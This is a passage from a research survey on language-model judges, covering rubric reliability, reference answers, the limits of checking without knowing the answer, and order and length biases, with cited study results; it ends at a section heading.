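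The judge was too lenient more often than it was too strict. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. Some false passes came from work that mentioned the right value somewhere but gave a different one as its answer. Some false fails came from requiring particular wording when the experts accepted an equivalent. The study covered only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, so the judge may do better or worse on minor formatting points.

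### How exact the criteria are

The table puts these results side by side.

| What the judge graded | Measure | Experts with each other | Best judge model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health answers, general criteria (Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues) | Macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| Health answers in Japan (Hisada and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.51 | 0.70, with settled verdicts |
| Legal and financial answers (Akyürek and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.605 |
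| Professional files (Singh and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.996 | 0.911 |

The judge that was by far the most reliable was also the only one that clearly fell short of the experts. Similarly, in pairwise comparisons, judge models looked as good as experts mainly where the experts disagreed among themselves. A developer should therefore prefer a judge that scores 0.91 when experts score nearly 1 over one that scores 0.60 when experts score 0.59.

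The most likely reason for the gap is how exact the criteria are. Each criterion in *MKA* states the value, tolerance or property the work should have. The judge only has to find a figure and check it, and doesn't receive the files needed to solve the task. The criteria for legal answers also cover matters such as how an answer handles uncertainty, and two lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it does this well enough.

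The *MKA* judge also had better tools, and its model is newer than those tested for *PRBench*. But GPT-6 Luna is not an outstanding judge in general, since it matched users' rankings poorly in Han and Kim's study. Those users were not experts and had no criteria to follow, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of exact criteria. The comparison does show that the same model can be nearly as reliable as an expert at one kind of judging but poor at predicting people's preferences.

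*Autorubric* (2026) has more direct but mixed evidence. It sorts 2,793 verdicts by the wording of the criterion. The disagreement rate was 21.5% overall, 27.9% for criteria that required critical analysis, and 14.8% for those that required a list of items. That fits the explanation, but criteria with a numerical threshold had the highest rate, 36.7%. Only 30 verdicts were of that kind, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

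Exact wording helps only if it captures what the experts meant. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model that saw no human verdicts rewrote the parts of a rubric that judge models disagreed on most. The judge models then agreed with each other more often, but they did not agree more with people. A vague criterion such as "gives adequate warnings" can have several precise meanings, and only the experts know which one they intended.

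### From verdicts to a score

Accurate verdicts on single criteria can still add up to a misleading score. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested both the verdicts and the overall score in *DRBench Pro*, a benchmark that measures how much relevant knowledge an AI-written research report covers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 300 criteria for each topic from linked Wikipedia articles. A report meets a criterion if it covers a particular connection between two subjects.

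The researchers compared three judge models' verdicts on single criteria with 3,695 verdicts that people had reviewed. The judges could answer "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a macro F1 of 0.806. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", its score rose to 0.893. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved much more, from 0.630 to 0.865, so most of its difficulty was with "partially satisfied". Part of the improvement is automatic, since merging two options removes every disagreement about which of them applies. Merging them also means that a report gets no credit for partly covering a point.

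At the level of whole reports, three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. The simplest score, the share of criteria that a report satisfied, had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' average rating of overall quality. Huang and colleagues then calculated a different score from the same verdicts. It gives each main direction of research equal weight, however many criteria that direction has, and gives less credit for a remote fact if the report never explains how it connects to the topic. The overall score is

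$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}$$

where *B* is breadth and *D* is depth. A report with a breadth of 0.9 and a depth of 0.1 gets 0.3, while a plain average would give it 0.5. This score's correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.83. The judge model's verdicts were identical in both cases, so the whole improvement came from how the researchers combined them. A test on new reports would show whether the formula works as well outside the set on which they compared the options.

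Even the choice between partial credit and full marks can change how well an AI appears to perform. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) graded AI answers to 615 questions from business school cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on an average question, but met all of them on only 49.6% of the questions.

Full marks are also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose the judge has a 2.1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, and its mistakes are independent. A perfect piece of work graded on 71 criteria, the average in *MKA*, would then get full marks only 22% of the time ($0.979^{71}$). Singh and her co-authors reported weighted shares of criteria for this reason.

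A rubric's weights can decide which work scores highest. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature graded 24 essays by AI models and 6 by students on a 100-point rubric. The AI essays had higher totals because they earned more points for organization and formal features. The student essays had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing. A teacher who cared more about those qualities could have weighted the rubric in the students' favor.

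### What a rubric leaves out

A judge model can apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad analysis a high score because the rubric doesn't cover its flaws. The sample rubric has no criterion for how a review organizes the field, which experts care about when they compare reviews, and no penalty for an invented experiment, because nobody expected one. Patel and his co-authors acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, where the judge does not check for false or unsupported statements outside the checklist. High agreement between the experts and the judge in these tests doesn't show that the rubric is complete, since both worked from the same list.

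A rubric can also contain wrong criteria. The rubric for one HealthBench conversation about chest pain awards 9 points for telling the user to call the emergency number in Brazil. When Hisada and colleagues translated the rubric into Japanese without adapting it, none of 54 AI answers earned those points. After they changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of them did. With this and other corrections, one answer's score rose from 0.51 to 0.84. Even a judge that made no mistakes would have given that answer the lower score under the uncorrected translation. The team also found errors in the original rubrics, such as an 8-point penalty for giving desirable first-aid instructions.

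Experts also write different rubrics for the same task. Patel and colleagues asked three people who had graded business cases to write their own rubrics for ten questions and grade an AI answer to each. The graders did this before seeing the rubric that a model had derived from the instructor's solution. Their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. One answer's scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

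The automatic scores were 6.4 percentage points higher than the human ones on average. The judge model may have been too lenient, or the automatic rubrics may have been easier to satisfy, since the people used their own. The automatic score was within 10 points of a person's score 40% of the time, and two people's scores were that close 46.7% of the time. With only ten questions, this is weak evidence that the automatic scores agreed with a person's nearly as well as another person's did.

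Defenders of rubrics can reply that anyone can read a rubric, notice that it omits, for example, how a review organizes the field, and add a criterion. When an expert or a judge model simply prefers one review to another, nobody can tell what they failed to consider. Rubrics can also differ without contradicting each other. Patel's annotators compared the automatic rubrics with their own and rated 96% of the automatic ones as either closely aligned or different but valid. But accepting a finished list is easier than thinking of the same items independently, so this figure probably overstates how much the annotators agreed about what matters.

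Review by a second expert helps, but it is better at spotting bad criteria than missing ones. For *PRBench*, a second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and independent experts later endorsed 93.9% of the criteria, but that figure doesn't measure whether the rubrics left any out.

Adding criteria to a rubric can create new problems. *Rubricon* (2026) tried to fill gaps by having a model compare AI answers with one expert's answer and turn the flaws it found into new criteria. These criteria required the expert's particular choices, so they risked penalizing other good answers. Combining criteria from several experts can also introduce contradictions. One HealthBench rubric awarded 7 points for advice to stop taking a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice, apparently because nobody had reconciled what different physicians had written.

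The reply is convincing for anything experts can name before they read the analysis, such as a necessary calculation or a well-known risk. It is much weaker for originality and unexpected errors. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers of research proposals hardly mentioned missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements until they saw the finished projects. A rubric written by these reviewers at the proposal stage would probably have left them out too.

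Having a model write the rubric saves time, but the rubric may reflect that model's own standards. In *DRBench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria, and a later model from the same family, Claude Opus 5, came first. When Huang and colleagues had another company's model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to show that the original criteria favored Claude Opus 5.

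### Rubrics against direct comparison

A direct test would be to have experts compare pairs of analyses without a rubric, then check whether the analyses they prefer also get higher rubric scores. *DRBench Pro* comes close, although its experts rated the reports one at a time. The improved scores had Kendall correlations of 0.70 to 0.75 with the experts' average ratings. Ignoring ties, the scores and the experts ranked 85% to 88% of the pairs of reports on a topic in the same order. It is encouraging that the scores predicted ratings of overall quality so well, because the criteria covered only knowledge.

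A badly made rubric can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment on JudgeBench, a test in which a judge picks the correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric. When it used a rubric that a model had written without special care, it was right 42.9% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

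Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues gave six language models extra medical training and measured the improvement with both methods, using Gemma-4-31B as the judge each time. On HealthBench, Gemma graded answers against the physicians' rubrics. It also compared each model's answers from before and after the training on five qualities, using a separate set of difficult cases written by clinicians. The last column shows the average share of these comparisons that the later answers won, with ties counting as half.

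| Model | Rubric gain, in points | Rubric gain, adjusted for length | New answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 10.0 | 4.6 | 80.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.0 | 9.1 | 72.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 16.1 | 6.1 | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.8 | −1.4 | 65.0% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 3.5 | −3.3 | 51.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 15.3 | 8.0 | 40.3% |

The two methods gave almost unrelated results, with a rank correlation of 0.03 between the unadjusted rubric gains and the preferences. EuroLLM-9B had one of the largest rubric gains, but Gemma preferred EuroLLM-9B's old answers in direct comparisons. Gemma-3-27B gained almost nothing on the rubrics but won 65% of its comparisons.

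Length probably explains some of this. EuroLLM-9B's answers became more than three times as long, and most of its gain was in completeness. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, but someone comparing two answers can notice that the longer one is less clear or less suited to the case. After the adjustment for length, the remaining rubric gains still don't match the preferences. The two methods also used different questions, so some models may have improved more on one kind of question.

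The direct comparisons aren't a firm standard either. EuroLLM-9B's new answers won against its old ones 34%, 51% or 71% of the time, depending on which of three judge models gave the overall verdict. Gemma had agreed moderately well with clinicians in an earlier check on other answers (a kappa of 0.58), but only on pairs where all the clinicians had chosen the same verdict. No clinician compared the six models' old and new answers, so it is unclear which method came closer to clinicians' preferences.

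## Judging correctness without knowing the answer

In the sample rubric for the two literature reviews, review A loses 9 points for claiming that encrypting the updates stops the finished model from revealing private data. A judge model with that rubric only has to find the claim, because an expert has already decided that it is false. Without the rubric, the judge has to recognize the error itself, and a judge that makes the same error would probably count the passage in the review's favor. The reliability of a judge without a rubric therefore depends partly on whether it can detect mistakes that it would also make.

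### Checking and solving

Some claims are much easier to check than to produce. Finding a paper that supports a sentence may take an afternoon, but anyone who opens the paper can soon see whether it does. A proof may take a mathematician years, but once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this difference "verification asymmetry".

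Other claims can't be checked this way. To judge a diagnosis, a doctor has to weigh the same symptoms and know the same diseases as the person who made it. A lawyer checking a reading of case law needs to know the cases, including any the author left out. Nobody can tell whether a forecast is right until the outcome is known, although anyone can check its arithmetic.

Tests on problems with known answers show a similar division. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models that solved more problems were generally better at checking solutions. The researchers measured a checker's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. This gain was consistently higher for mathematical and logical problems.

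*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar advantage in advanced mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, and each judged steps correctly more often than it had written correct ones. This is a low bar, though, because a model that approved every step would judge steps correctly as often as it had written correct ones.

The advantage is less dependable with facts. People can often recognize a name they couldn't recall, and models can do something similar. But in experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found this advantage only when a model's exposure to the fact during training fell within a certain range. An obscure provision of procurement law could easily fall outside that range.

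At the extreme, a judge can check an answer only by working out its own and comparing the two. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, derived how well such a judge can do. Let *c* be the probability that the judge would reach the right answer itself, and *k* the number of possible answers. The probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half, is then at most

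$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck - 1}{2(k - 1)}$$

With four possible answers, a judge that would answer correctly 25% of the time scores 0.5, the same as guessing. One that would answer correctly 70% of the time scores 0.80. If the answers are free text, *k* is practically unlimited and the same judge scores 0.85, because its own wrong answer will rarely match the one it is grading. These scores are upper limits, since models often give the same wrong answer.

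Chen and his co-authors found that judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but were useful on factual questions and graduate-level science. They compared right and wrong answers to the same question. This precaution is important because a judge could otherwise often be right without reading the answers, by giving a low score to every answer to a difficult-looking question.

The formula applies only to questions with one right answer, so it covers many of the individual claims in an analysis but not the analysis as a whole. It also underestimates the accuracy of a judge that has a rubric, outside evidence or a quick test, such as checking whether the units make sense.

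### Finance questions

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM judge's grading depends on its own ability to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. One question was how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all 200.

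Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure", with the expert-written answer for reference. A single mistake made an answer incorrect. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the models, all from 2024, then acted as judges. Since each had also answered the questions, the researchers knew which questions it could answer correctly.

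The table shows each judge's kappa with the human verdicts when it graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | No reference, question it got right | No reference, question it got wrong | Expert's answer as reference, question it got right | Expert's answer as reference, question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
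| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

On questions they had answered wrongly themselves, the judges scored at most 0.18 without a reference answer and at least 0.56 with the expert's answer. The reference mattered more than model size, and the small Qwen model with a reference could outperform GPT-4o without one.

Some judging methods, including one of those compared in *JudgeBench* (2024), have the model write its own reference answer before it grades. When Krumdick's judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, writing a reference helped only on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own. When the judges graded one answer at a time, the effect was mixed, and no judge's kappa exceeded 0.23 on the questions it had answered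 incorrectly.

Missing knowledge probably explains most of the gap in agreement between questions a judge got right and questions it got wrong, because providing the expert's answer restored agreement on the latter. Those questions may also be harder to grade. The judges graded their own answers among the others, which may have widened the gap, since a judge that approved whatever it had written would grade its own answer correctly only when that answer was right.

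A more serious worry is that the people marking the answers used the same reference as the judges, which could have made their verdicts more alike. Krumdick and his co-authors provide a partial check by also giving the judges reference answers that GPT-4o had written and the experts had marked as correct. On questions the judges had got wrong, average kappa rose from 0.22 without a reference to 0.52 with the GPT-4o references and 0.57 with the expert-written ones. The benefit therefore came mainly from having a correct answer, regardless of who wrote it.

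Experts could save some work by checking a model's reference answer instead of writing one, but they can't skip the check. MT-Bench came with reference answers by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and his co-authors examined were either wrong or had invalid reasoning. In their tests, judges did worse with references that contained deliberate errors (average kappa 0.21) than with no reference (0.46) or with the answer to an unrelated question (0.50).

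Judges don't always follow the reference, either. Some of Krumdick's judges identified a reference as wrong and overrode it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often do this when researchers swap in a reference that conflicts with what the model learned in training. This helps when the reference is wrong, but if a tax rate has changed since the model's training, the judge may mark an up-to-date answer as a mistake.

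### An exam for Polish adjudicators

A reference answer solved most of the problem in the finance study, but it helped much less in a study of a legal exam, where the judge model had to grade long written judgments.

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides public procurement disputes. Candidates for membership take an exam in which they have two hours to write a judgment from the facts of a case. To pass, they need at least 50 out of 100 points and must make no fundamental errors. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had three models take the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the models' judgments.

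| Criterion, with maximum | GPT-4.1, committee | GPT-4.1, judge | Claude, committee | Claude, judge | Bielik, committee | Bielik, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Language (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

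The totals include another 10-point criterion, which Karp and his co-authors call the flow of the logic but the judge's prompt defines as the clarity of the ruling. The committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o also ranked Claude first instead of GPT-4.1, and its scores for the best and worst judgments differed by only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's. The two criteria on law and facts account for 47 to 50 points of the difference between the committee's and GPT-4o's totals for each model.

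The judge model, GPT-4o, underestimated the seriousness of one legal error even though its prompt included a list of correct answers. According to the list, the appeal should succeed because the public buyer should have asked the bidder for missing documents under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik relied on Article 107(3) instead. GPT-4o called this a "minor discrepancy" and deducted 2 points out of 30. The committee found that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue and offered no interpretation of the law.

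GPT-4o missed all the errors in Claude's judgment. The committee found several misapplied provisions and some that do not exist, but GPT-4o described the provisions as "correctly referenced", though not fully explained. The list of answers named the provisions that a good judgment would use, but it couldn't be used to check whether other articles were real, which a search of the statute would have shown.

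Fluent writing also swayed the committee members. They found GPT-4.1's text convincing at first glance and saw only on closer reading that it described a problem that was not in the case.

The study is very small, with one case, three texts and one judge model from 2024. The committee knew that AI had written the judgments and may have marked them more harshly for it, although they denied this. GPT-4o did not mark any human candidates' work, so it is unknown whether it would have given them about 90 points as well. Karp and his co-authors also contradict themselves about one of the errors, the number of adjudicators who should have heard the case. These limitations do not easily explain a difference of 28 points to 0, but they make the result a weak guide to other exams and newer judges.

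### Numbers and terms in drilling reports

A judge can also fail when comparing an output with a reference answer. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues studied a system that turns sensor readings from an oil well into sentences for the daily drilling report. The judge had to score each sentence from 0 to 10 by how well it matched a reference sentence.

In one example, the reference sentence describes a crew lowering a 12¼-inch drilling assembly from 6,213 to 6,401 feet and washing down the last section. The generated sentence looks similar but gets the size, both depths and part of the work wrong. It describes a 12½-inch hole, depths of 6,250 to 6,350 feet, and a crew that is drilling.

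Benzine and his co-authors tried a short prompt and a longer one that was based on experts' instructions and had eight weighted criteria. Matching the main operation counted for half of the score. In a third version, a separate program, rather than the judge, added up the points. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters reliably kept track of the numbers and technical terms. Smaller models missed them even with the criteria, and the longer prompts could make their scores worse. The researchers think small models apply the criteria wrongly, so a more detailed prompt gives them more chances to make mistakes.

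The small models failed even though the judges were given the correct sentence each time. The large models also did better with the experts' criteria than with the short prompt, so the judges still needed experts to tell them which differences were important.

### Giving the judge sources and tools

Defenders of judge models can reply that a judge can be given the source documents, a search engine and a program that does the arithmetic. Many of the failures above come from judges that had none of these.

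*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judge models, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on seven public benchmarks and varied only what the judge saw. What the judge saw mattered more than which model it was. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the necessary material, the answers got worse on instruction following and question answering. Showing the judge about a tenth of the source text provided almost all of the benefit of showing it the full text.

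*DEER* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written expert reports, uses such a judge. One model scores each report using guidance that experts wrote for that task. Another extracts the factual claims, opens the web pages the report cites and checks whether they support the claims. If a claim has no citation, the system looks elsewhere in the report for the citation it depends on. Grading a report costs about $0.50 to $1.00. The judge in the study by Singh and colleagues had similar tools, but its criteria also stated the correct values.

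Giving a judge more material does not always help. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a reference answer helped on questions with a single answer. But when the judge already had the article for a news summary, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of having the article. The judges may have compared the two summaries and paid less attention to the article. A literature review is more like a news summary than an accounting question, so a developer should test whether a reference review helps the judge before relying on one.

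*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, found that a judge prompt with a reference answer did as well as or better than a plain one. The best judge agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.75. But a prompt that combined the reference with step-by-step reasoning did worse than the plain prompt.

### Newer judge models

Judge models have become much better at recognizing correct answers since the finance and exam studies. GPT-4o, which served as a judge in both, did little better than chance on JudgeBench. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% on that benchmark, Qwen3.6-27B 90.9% and Gemma-4-31B 88.3%. The last two are small enough to be cheap judges. Not every recent model does this well, however, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 71.4%.

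This is expected on Chen and his co-authors' account. Models can now answer many more of these questions, so they can also judge the answers. Some may have seen the questions in training, since the benchmark has been public since 2024. Chen and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on public benchmarks tends to overstate the ability it can use when grading. Even so, much of the improvement is probably real, and a current model would very likely do better than GPT-4o on the finance questions.

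The gap may remain for analyses, because developers want to evaluate their newest systems on work that those systems still find difficult, and a judge of the same generation will often find it difficult too. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tests agents such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on long financial tasks. Its judge consistently rated AI work higher than human experts did, even with a detailed rubric. The rubric raised the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.20 to 0.62, but this gain came from the experts' knowledge, and the judge was still too generous, as GPT-4o had been with the Polish judgments. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, matched experts on most qualities of research ideas but not on soundness, the quality closest to correctness.

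### Errors that a reference answer cannot reveal

An analysis can match the reference answer and still be flawed, for example because its reasoning is bad. The Polish committee found that Claude's ruling was largely correct but its reasoning was contradictory. A judge that only compared the ruling with the answer list would have missed the contradiction.

An analysis may also make false claims that the reference never mentions, like Claude's non-existent articles. To catch these, the judge has to check each claim against a source, which is harder for it than comparing two answers. In *FinLFQA* (2025), GPT-4o had both the correct answer and the companies' financial reports. Its scores correlated at about 0.81 with those of annotators with finance backgrounds on whether an answer was accurate and whether its numbers were right, but at only 0.63 on whether the reports supported the answer's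 claims.

Omissions are even harder to catch. If a review of federated learning and the reference review both leave out an important attack, every sentence and citation can still pass the check, and only someone who knows the field would notice the gap. The same is true if the reference contains a mistake, and the judge will then penalize any review that gets that point right.

The only real reference for a forecast is what happens later, and even that can mislead. A report may recommend a share that rises for reasons not given in it, or include a sensible warning about a risk that doesn't materialize. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about companies and markets, has its judge check answers against evidence from the relevant date rather than a reference answer. The judge can then assess whether a conclusion was reasonable given what was known at the time, but needs much of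 the analyst's knowledge to do so well.

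## Biases towards order, length and presentation

Judge bias is a systematic shift in a judge's verdicts caused by something other than the quality being judged. Even a judge model that knows the subject may choose one literature review over another because it came first in the prompt, is longer or has more headings.

To test for a bias, researchers change one feature of a comparison without changing the quality of either text, then check whether the verdict changes. But some judges also change their verdicts at random when they get the identical prompt again, mostly on nearly tied pairs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a roughly 40-fold difference in stability between judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore sent every unaltered prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from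 the share that changed when the feature was altered. If a fake citation changes 12 of 100 verdicts and repetition alone changes 5, the citation accounts for 7. They call the difference a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 percentage points.

A judge may also have a legitimate preference. For *JudgeProfile*, researchers at Meta asked judge models which of two answers was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes. On one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 on the overall winner. All 19 found the same plan more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent answers about insight all found the other plan more insightful. Across the dataset, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement came from how they weighed the attributes, which doesn't make either side biased. However, they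 agreed on only 64.2% of the comparisons of factual accuracy, where a disagreement usually means that one judge is wrong.

Editing a text to change its length or tone may also make it better or worse, whereas changing the order of two texts doesn't affect their quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) checked whether edits had changed the quality of answers by having six computer science students compare 500 edited answers with the originals.

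### Order

Suppose a judge model compares 100 pairs of literature reviews twice, once with review A first and once with review B first. In 70 pairs it chooses the same review both times. In 24 it chooses whichever review came first, and in 6 whichever came second. Its verdict flips in 30 of the 100 pairs, a flip rate of 30%. In each of those 30 pairs, one of the two verdicts must be wrong unless the reviews are equally good.

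The judge also favors the first position, by 24 to 6 among the 30 pairs whose verdicts flipped. A 15 to 15 split would give the same 30% flip rate but no overall lean. If repeating the original order changes 4 verdicts, the order itself accounts for only about 26 of the 30 flips.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran this test on 17 judge models in spring 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off or kept short where possible. It used MT-Bench, which has general chat questions, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows some of the flip rates.

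| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B flipped its verdict on more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs, but it was among the most repeatable judges, with an alpha of 0.98 between repeated runs on that benchmark. A developer who tested only repeatability would have thought it excellent.

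*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) shows the same contrast in four small open-weight judges. Repeating the prompt changed none of 100 verdicts, as expected, because the models were set to always choose the most likely next word. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge. On a larger set of JudgeBench pairs, the judges were right 60% to 69% of the time when their verdict stayed the same after the swap. When it changed, they were right about half the time, which is unavoidable if the two verdicts contradict each other.

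LLM judges sometimes flip their verdict when the order of two texts is swapped, and flips are more common when the texts are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. The summaries were nearly equal in length, and the judges could not declare a tie. Flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%.

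The layout of the prompt also affected which position the judges favored. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article after the summaries, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. An evaluator who moves the source text within the prompt should therefore repeat the swap test.

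Order bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a moderate flip rate in the study by Norman and colleagues, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose whichever of two news summaries came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once.

The newest judges do much better, at least on ordinary questions. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When one answer in a pair was known to be better, swapping the order of the answers hardly changed the models' verdicts. Nobody has shown that this holds for two long investment reports of similar quality.

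Position bias does limited harm to a ranking of systems if the evaluator randomizes the order. Each system then comes first about half the time, so the bias acts like random error. Randomizing the order doesn't help with biases towards length or formatting, because a system that writes long reviews does so in every comparison.

### Length

A longer analysis is often better. For example, a review of federated learning that explains an attack another review leaves out will probably be longer, and a judge is right to prefer it. The correlation between length and winning therefore doesn't show whether a judge is biased. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges they checked for this on MT-Bench. In the study of *Guardian* summaries, before the researchers equalized the lengths, the correlation was about 0.25 and the longer summary won 74% of the time. The two studies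 shared two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, so the difference must come largely from the texts and the prompts.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. They start from a common model of how a judge chooses between analyses *a* and *b*, with *a* shown first:

$$\Pr(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

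Here *θ* is an analysis's quality, *x* is its length, *c* is the judge's preference for length, and *κ* is the advantage of coming first. The function *σ* turns the total into a probability. If we add *δ* times its length to every analysis's quality and subtract *δ* from *c*, the model predicts the same verdicts. The verdicts therefore can't show whether the judge favors length or longer analyses are better. Xu and colleagues collected 26 times as many comparisons and were no closer to telling the two apart.

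Statistical corrections for length assume that length and quality are unrelated. The correction helped on a test whose worse answers look deceptively attractive, but made results worse on news summaries, where it removed some real differences in quality along with the bias. Evaluators can test for position bias without this assumption, because they can show the judge the same two analyses in both orders. They can test for length bias in a similar way by showing the judge the same content at two lengths.

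In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested LLM judges for length bias with two sets of pairs. The first set paired 50 answers with versions that a model had expanded to nearly three times their length without adding facts, so a judge that ignores length should call each pair a tie. The second set paired 25 thorough answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length, and here the longer answer was better. A judge that favours length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that assesses quality would do so only in the second.

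All five judges did well on the cut answers, choosing the complete version 88% to 100% of the time, but they differed on the padded ones. The middle column below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. The last column is the share in which it chose the answer in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type, minus the share in which it chose the same content in plain prose.

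| Judge | Preference for padded answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on the padded answers is up to ±0.28, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance. Even if the preference for shorter answers is real, it may not be a bias, since readers have reason to prefer an answer that gives the same facts in a third of the words.

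Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges, some as recent as Claude Opus 4.8, on answers built from true and false statements. They lengthened some answers with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. Several cheaper judges preferred the lengthened answers. As a result, a ranking based on Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts found only half of the five best answers, and more comparisons didn't improve it. Correcting for length raised the figure to 82%. The strongest judges didn't prefer the lengthened answers, and the correction made no difference to their rankings.

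GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with authoritative-sounding clauses every time but marked down plain padding. Lukassen and colleagues added padding to the better answer in each pair, which affected the verdicts of all five of the 2026 language models they tested. However, that answer was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. Padding may have removed that advantage, so some of the changed verdicts could be correct.

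### Formatting, tone and citations

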